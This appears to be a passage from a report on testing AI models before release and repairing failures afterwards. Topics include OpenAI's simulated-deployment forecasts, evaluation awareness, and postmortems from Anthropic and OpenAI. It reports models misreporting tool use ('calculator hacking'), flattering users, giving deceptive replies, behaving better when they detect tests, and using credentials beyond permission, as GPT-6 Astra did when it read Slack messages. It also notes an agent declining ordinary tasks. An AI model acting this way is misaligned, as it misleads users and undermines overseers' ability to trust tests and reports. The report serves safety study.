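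Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those cases, and a developer cannot identify them beforehand. A developer would benefit more from knowing how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those cases.

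The best of these forecasts was for false claims about tools. GPT-5.2 had made them in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198, and the real rate was 207. One of the failed forecasts predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127, but it rose to 322.

The simulation's rate forecasts also beat those from Challenging Prompts on six of nine kinds of forbidden content, with a p-value of 0.047. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the results, though the correction reduced the simulation's advantage. They also corrected a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2 that had favoured the simulation in the comparison with a forecast of no change.

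### Calculator hacking

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. For example, if a user asks for the total cost of a trip, the model might type a sum into the browser tool and present the total as something it looked up. Even if the total is correct, this misleads the user about where it came from. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but that its developers did not intend.

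Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated search found the behaviour, so the method could have warned OpenAI in advance. Calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period, and it was fairly common. This one success does not show how often the search would find rarer misbehaviour.

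For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The rate had tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, although the forecast implied that the problem had almost disappeared. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because the forecast corresponds to about 3 cases in roughly 200,000 simulated replies, and the real rate would have produced about 70.

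### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from the real service, or because people's conversations have changed since the testers took their sample. To separate these causes, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from after its own release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

r_old/r_real = (r_old/r_new) × (r_new/r_real)

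Here r_old is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on the older conversations, r_new is its simulated rate on the newer ones, and r_real is its rate in real use. The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the change in conversations, and the second measures the effect of the test environment. If the three rates were 5, 10 and 40, using the older conversations would have halved the forecast, and the test environment would have divided it by four. The two effects can also cancel out, so a forecast can be accurate even when the simulation is unrealistic.

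The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. This implies the environment made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software than ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this.

Developers can look for such errors before a release by simulating the model already in use. Simulated GPT-5.2, for example, produced harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 56.0 in real use. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast in the same proportion would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the real rate of 63.4. But across the nine kinds of forbidden content, this correction would have improved four forecasts, worsened four and left one almost unchanged.

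Forecast errors caused by changes in conversations may be easier to reduce. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, so the researchers now think sampling only the most recent conversations may be better. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

### Simulating an agent's tools

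A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. If testers gave an unreleased agent access to live systems, it could delete files or leak data during the test, which is the kind of harm they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' replies. They gave this simulator four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that a repeated tool call gets the same reply
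- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of tool calls and replies from other tasks
- read-only access to network services

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model acting as judge saw one real and one simulated run of each task and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

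A simulated run may differ from a real one in ways that affect the agent's behaviour, even if a judge can't tell them apart. A more direct check is to simulate a model already in use and compare its simulated and real rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 and found that the two roughly agreed within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and the employees of one company.

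### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described evidence of this in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test, and less when they strengthened that awareness.

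Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test for deception or other unwanted aims) and, separately, for any discussion of graders or oversight.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
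|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9%–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0%–26.8% |
| Reasoning about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8%–76% |

Models can often recognize ordinary tests by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, so evaluation awareness probably does not explain why they predict changes badly. The way OpenAI selected them is a better explanation.

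Newer models may more easily recognise a simulation as a test. OpenAI included simulated results in its safety reports for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and in September 2026 it published results for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. According to OpenAI, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because so few runs were flagged, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

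Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The simulation may not have caused all of Astra's difference from the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models, because Astra might show evaluation awareness more often than those models in real use too. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, somewhat less often than in the earlier experiment.

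When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so it may recognise tests more often than its written reasoning shows.

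Awareness of being tested was far more common in ordinary tests. Apollo Research found it in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests was not substantial evidence about its alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed even more signs of awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time and so regards a steady score as a sign of decline.

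### Failures that the simulation can miss

The simulation misses most rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a sample of a million is less than 10%. Even if 200,000 replies contain no instance of a misbehaviour, its rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000 under the 3/n bound. The researchers suggest a form of importance sampling to estimate the rates of rare failures.

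Because the new model writes only one reply, the simulation cannot show how users would respond to it or where the conversation would lead. A model might, for example, send a lonely user hundreds of messages that each seem harmless but together encourage the user to depend on it. In early trials, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those trials do not rule out failures that develop over weeks.

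Replayed conversations also miss new kinds of use, because people may give a more capable model tasks that nobody gave the old one, or connect it to new tools. The main study's sample also left out conversations with file attachments, business accounts, software that calls the model directly, and ChatGPT's Temporary Chats. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, a group that somebody planning a crime might well avoid.

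Finally, a forecast can match the later measurement even if both are wrong. The same grading model produces both figures, so if it overlooks some kind of deception in the simulation, it will probably overlook it in real use too. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the grader also relies on the written reasoning of the model being graded, so it would miss more if future models stopped writing down what they intend to do.

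### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private records, but they can run the same procedure on public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to earlier OpenAI models.

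The researchers had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the conversations are older than the behaviour. Across three versions of GPT-5, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Using WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

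Such forecasts are much less reliable for agents. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour closely connected with agents' tasks, including false claims about tools or finished work, than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they have little in common with an agent's work.

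WildChat also lets researchers compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that creates artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

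The researchers are unsure how to interpret this. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or common faults such as invented facts may largely determine both rankings. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

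## From test results to repairs

When a stress test exposes an unsafe failure, developers have to reproduce it, find its cause, repair the system, test it again and release the new version. A mistake at any stage can leave users no safer than before, or worse off.

### One finding from start to finish

Suppose the cheque reader passes its test at 20 lux, but at 10 lux it reads a £100 cheque as "£700" with a confidence score of 0.95, and the app credits the wrong amount. The testers run the same photograph through the app again. It makes the same mistake, so they can reproduce the failure to study it. They then take 50 new photographs of the cheque in the same light, and the app misreads 12 of them.

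To find the cause, the testers change one thing at a time. With the phone's noise reduction turned off, the app misreads only 1 photograph in 50. Noise reduction smooths out the grain in dark pictures, but here it also blurs the pen strokes, so a 1 can look like a 7. A separate fault makes the confidence score too high for dark photographs.

| Repair | For the cheque reader | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
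| Retrain | Train the model on dark photographs | Takes weeks, and may not help in even darker rooms |
| Add a guard | Compare the amount in figures with the amount in words | Fails if the app misreads both in the same way |
| Narrow the permitted use | Reject photographs taken below 20 lux | Needs a reliable measure of light |
| Improve the fallback | Turn on the flash and ask for another photograph | The flash may cause glare |

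Rejecting dark photographs is the quickest repair and turns an unsafe failure into a safe one. The bank can do that first and retrain the model later.

The testers then repeat the test on several models of phone, with 300 cheques that the developers have not seen. They include light levels just above and below 20 lux, where a small error in measuring the light would let a dark photograph through. They also rerun the tests in good light, in case the new rule rejects photographs that the app used to read correctly. They keep the original photograph as a regression test.

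The bank releases the new version to 1% of customers first. If customers send 10,000 dim photographs a day, this group sends about 100. If the app still credits a wrong amount for one in 1,000 of these photographs, the bank has about a 50% chance of seeing even one error in a week. A second week with 10% of customers raises the chance to over 99.9%. The bank should compare the credits with the cheques itself, because few customers will complain about an extra £600.

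Finally, the developers update the record of safe conditions. The new entry might read: "Version 5 rejects photographs taken below 20 lux. At 10 lux it rejected all 300 test photographs. Repeat this test if a phone maker changes how its cameras measure light."

### Who can block a release

Someone needs the power to stop a release if the repair fails its test. At the bank, this could be a risk manager who does not report to the team that built the app. The test plan already sets the threshold. A light level fails at the first wrong credit.

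OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers much larger risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. OpenAI does not release a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level. When it accepts a risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. Its Safety Advisory Group and, in some cases, outside experts advise on this.

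OpenAI sets performance levels for its tests in advance, but the framework describes risk levels in words, such as whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help with known biological threats. The final decision therefore depends partly on judgement, so the people who make it have more room to approve a doubtful release than the bank's risk manager has.

A threshold is also useful after release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using data from live operation to check whether Waymo's cars still meet the measures used to approve them.

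### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long prompts | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
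| Corrupted output | 25 August | Replies to English prompts could contain Thai or Chinese characters | Return to the old settings on 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Late August | The software sometimes dropped the most likely next token | Return to the old code, from 4 September |

The routing fault affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour two days later. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had far more trouble than others.

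Anthropic had run its usual benchmarks and safety tests, and it normally releases changes to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it can complete a test task despite a fault. The test scores also varied too much by chance to show the faults clearly. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault caused different symptoms on different types of computer, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

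A rough calculation shows how easily chance could hide the routing fault. Suppose a model passes 80% of a benchmark's tasks, and that 0.8% of the tasks go to a faulty server and all fail. The score falls to 79.4%. Testers would need about 60,000 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If they ran the benchmark on a separate test server, they would never encounter the fault, because it was in the routing of live traffic.

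Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before a release, has developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems. The last change deals directly with the routing fault.

The check for unexpected characters can be far more sensitive than an average score. If one English reply in 1,000 contains a stray Thai character, a sample of 3,000 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one such reply, while a working system would produce almost none. But the check detects only stray characters, so it would miss a fault that made Claude forgetful.

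### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's tests had a different weakness. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please, or "sycophantic". It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Testing each change separately could not reveal this combined effect.

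The combined model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial was a poor test for flattery because it measured users' approval, which flattery tends to increase. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

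OpenAI repaired the model in two steps. On Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an extra trial stage for volunteers. Previously, the tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had used measures of deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. It now committed to treating deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement.

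A later model provides some evidence that the repair worked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In trials with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. The similarity of these results suggests that the improvement extends beyond the test messages. But the real-use figures were preliminary, and if the same scoring method produced both results, it could have missed the same kinds of flattery in each.

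### What later postmortems show

Anthropic had another series of complaints in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the software around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default, to shorten long waits. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A fault deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
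- On 16 April, it told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests had shown a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The first of these was a decision that users disliked rather than a failure that tests had missed. Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning gave slightly worse results, and the company had accepted this in return for speed.

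It is hard to tell from these events whether the changes of 2025 worked. Anthropic could immediately rule out a fault in the servers that run its models, as better monitoring of those servers should allow. But neither its tests nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first, and early complaints again looked like normal variation. Anthropic says users' reports ultimately allowed it to find and fix the faults. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions by then.

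The deletion fault had got through human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions staff tried. A test could have caught it by moving the session's clock forward an hour and checking, over several turns, which reasoning the software still sent to the model.

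Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and measures the effect of individual lines. It promised longer trials and gradual releases for changes that might reduce the quality of answers. More of its staff will use the same version as the public. Anthropic also replayed the mistake by giving the faulty code to its automatic reviewer. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the company already knew where the fault was.

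OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more harmless problem. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, because a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured replies that mentioned such creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per reply as elsewhere. The habit then spread to replies without the personality.

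OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex for that model. An instruction can suppress a habit quickly without removing what the model has learned, and OpenAI notes that changing a system prompt has a more limited effect than further training. A dangerous habit could spread the way the goblins did, so a developer that finds one late may have to choose between delaying a model and relying on a weaker repair.

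### Replaying old failures without their fixes

Developers rarely check whether an old fix is still needed. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes such a check, made in October 2026 for a personal collection of files on job applications, language study and deadlines. Coding agents edited the files every day for six weeks, under a shared set of written rules and automatic checks.

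For each of five past failures, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi made two copies of the files as they were just before the fix, then applied the fix, and nothing else, to one copy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then attempted the original task three times in each copy. The table shows how often the failure occurred.

| Past failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving counts out of date after adding a file | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
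| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping notes that the agent had not yet saved | Block on the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

Only the check on counts clearly made a difference. When the agent tried to save its work, the check rejected it and listed the numbers that were wrong, and the agent corrected them. In the third run with this fix, the agent declined the task.

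Two of the failures were also tested on older models and on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the forbidden dash in one of three letters written without the check. Sonnet 5 used it once with the check on and removed it after the check rejected the letter. Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini did not use the dash in any of 12 letters. The written rule about time estimates made no difference to Sonnet 4.5, which greatly overestimated in two of three runs with it and two of three without it.

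The results suggest that the written rule about reversed decisions is no longer necessary with Sonnet 5.5, but they are weak evidence for removing it. A failure that occurs in none of three runs could still have a true rate as high as 63%. Even the difference for the counts, 3 of 3 against 0 of 2, would arise 10% of the time if the check did nothing.

The results also do not show that the block on dangerous commands is unnecessary. The agent never tried the command in the replay, so the replay did not test the block. In 74 logs of ordinary work, the program behind this block stopped 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the shared history of the files.

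The newer model may not be the reason most of the failures disappeared. The original failures involved Claude Opus models and a different agent program, and the rewritten tasks may have left out whatever triggered them. The replays also used the computer's real clock, so old deadlines looked imminent, and a rule about urgent deadlines led Sonnet 5.5 to decline 7 of its 30 runs.

All of this comes from the files of one person, who also wrote most of the fixes, chose the failures and settled disagreements about how to classify them. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about a large company's software. The method is easier to apply elsewhere. Together, the 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. At that price, a developer could run each of the ten combinations 100 times for about $120.

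### Repairs fitted to the test

If developers try many repairs on one set of cases and keep the best, some of the improvement will be luck. For example, suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a test of 100 cases. If the developers try 20 changes that make no difference, the best of them will score about 87% on average. On 100 new cases, it will score about 80% again.

The remedy is to hold back some test cases until the repair is complete, and to replace them after a few uses. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi reports that Wang and colleagues found that programs which automatically rewrite an agent's instructions often tailor those instructions too closely to the benchmark, and then do no better than simple methods on held-back tasks. This shows why developers need held-back cases, but not how many.

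A repair can also fit one kind of test too closely, even if the cases are new. OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model with deliberately broken tools and impossible tasks, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3.

| Test | Failure | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing with broken tools | Deceptive reply | 61% | 11% |
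| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive reply | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks | Deceptive reply | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Answering when it should decline | 56% | 47% |

The first three tests closely resemble situations that OpenAI used in training. The model improved least on AbstentionBench, which outside researchers created and which covers a wider range of questions that have no proper answer. This pattern is consistent with a repair that carried over only partly to new situations. However, the tests measure different things and the two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole pattern.

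### Rules and tests that only accumulate

Each incident gives developers a reason to add a rule or a test, but hardly anything prompts them to remove one. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 software projects in which instruction files for coding agents grew by 226% on average over their lifetimes. In the October case study, the written rules grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words in six weeks. Limiting the length of the main file did not help, because rules moved into other files. Manual editing cut the text by 32%, but it grew by 27% over the next three weeks.

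The harm from long instructions is less certain than the growth in their length. An experiment with 1,650 sessions, which the study also cites, found that a file's length had no significant effect on how well agents followed it. In another study, such files raised costs by more than 20% without consistently helping agents complete their tasks.

Rare false failures add up in a large test suite. If each of 500 tests wrongly fails once in 1,000 runs, about 39% of full runs will contain at least one false failure. Developers may then get used to rerunning the suite until it passes and overlook a real failure.

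Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends that developers decide which rules to remove by recording which model version made each rule necessary and replaying the original failure without the rule after every upgrade. The small replay study is the only evidence here that this works. Removing old tests requires a little more care. OpenAI planned to stop publishing one set of tests for forbidden content because its recent models passed nearly all of it, and created a harder set. But a test that every model passes can still detect the return of an old fault, so it is worth keeping if it is reliable and cheap to run, especially if the fault could do serious harm.

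### Fixes that cause new failures

The third of Anthropic's faults in 2025 began with a workaround for an earlier problem. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token when running on Google's TPU chips with the temperature at zero. This happened because some calculations used 16 bits for each number and others used 32, so they rounded differently. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, for example, round to the same value with 16 bits but remain different with 32, so two parts of the software could identify different tokens as the most likely.

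In August 2025, Anthropic corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model settings, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly slower.

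Developers can reduce this risk by first releasing the real repair with the workaround still in place, then removing the workaround in a separate change and testing again with many batch sizes. If answers got worse after the second step, the removal would be the likely cause.

The October case study includes a similar example. To stop agents from editing old copies of files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set up a timer that regularly fetched the latest ones. The timer also ran while agents were working, and it set their unfinished edits aside and put them back 197 times, sometimes causing conflicts, until a new check paused it during sessions. Another fix, the block on dangerous commands, stopped a harmless edit that quoted one.

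Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends that a person approve each new rule and that developers first check that whatever used to work still does. The study did not test this advice, and changes to its rules already required human approval. A gradual release adds some protection, but only if the developers measure something that the new fault would change. Anthropic's small first releases did not reveal its faults in 2025.

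### Incidents that nobody records

Developers cannot build a test from a failure they have forgotten or never noticed. The case study recorded 118 failures but left out small mistakes that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi corrected in conversation with an agent. The number also depended on how hard anyone looked. Language models found 35 of the 48 cases of outdated documentation in searches on a single day.

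Such searches can recover some missing incidents. In a test with 47 known out-of-date statements, one search by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half, and three searches together found 64%. In each search, at least 93% of the reported problems were real. But nine searches with three different models all missed the same 12 statements, so repeating a search only partly solves the problem.

Staff also need a way to report what they see. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had misbehaved, for example by concealing mistakes or seeking passwords and keys without permission. The earliest dated from October 2025. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can now flag a suspected case for review, and can appeal to senior leaders if others decide against disclosure. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within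 six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while more complex cases take longer. The process is voluntary, and its success will depend partly on how many incidents staff notice.

### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is one way to comply but is not always required.

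Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn in use. Their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A lender's model could have this problem if it learned only from loans it had approved, because its training data would never show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

The article does not set a failure rate or a level of stress. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, interprets the article as calling for recorded tests of robustness under "difficult or imperfect conditions". A developer who had followed NIST's suggestions would already have such records.

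These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies.

Two US states require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. To meet these requirements, OpenAI investigates an incident's cause, extent and effects, then decides whether the law requires a report and gathers the relevant information.

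These reports are unlikely to be detailed enough to recreate an incident. SB 53 requires little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description in plain language. A report due within 72 hours may also come before the cause is known. Anthropic, for example, needed more than a week to find and confirm the fault that deleted Claude's reasoning. Because the laws focus on catastrophic risks, they probably would not have required reports on the flattering GPT-4o update or either set of faults at Anthropic.

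Voluntary postmortems can be more useful to testers. Anthropic published a short code snippet that reproduces the rounding problem, as well as the exact wording of the instruction that made Claude Code worse. Anyone with access to the same models can run coding tasks with and without that instruction, although Anthropic did not name the evaluation that showed the 3% drop.
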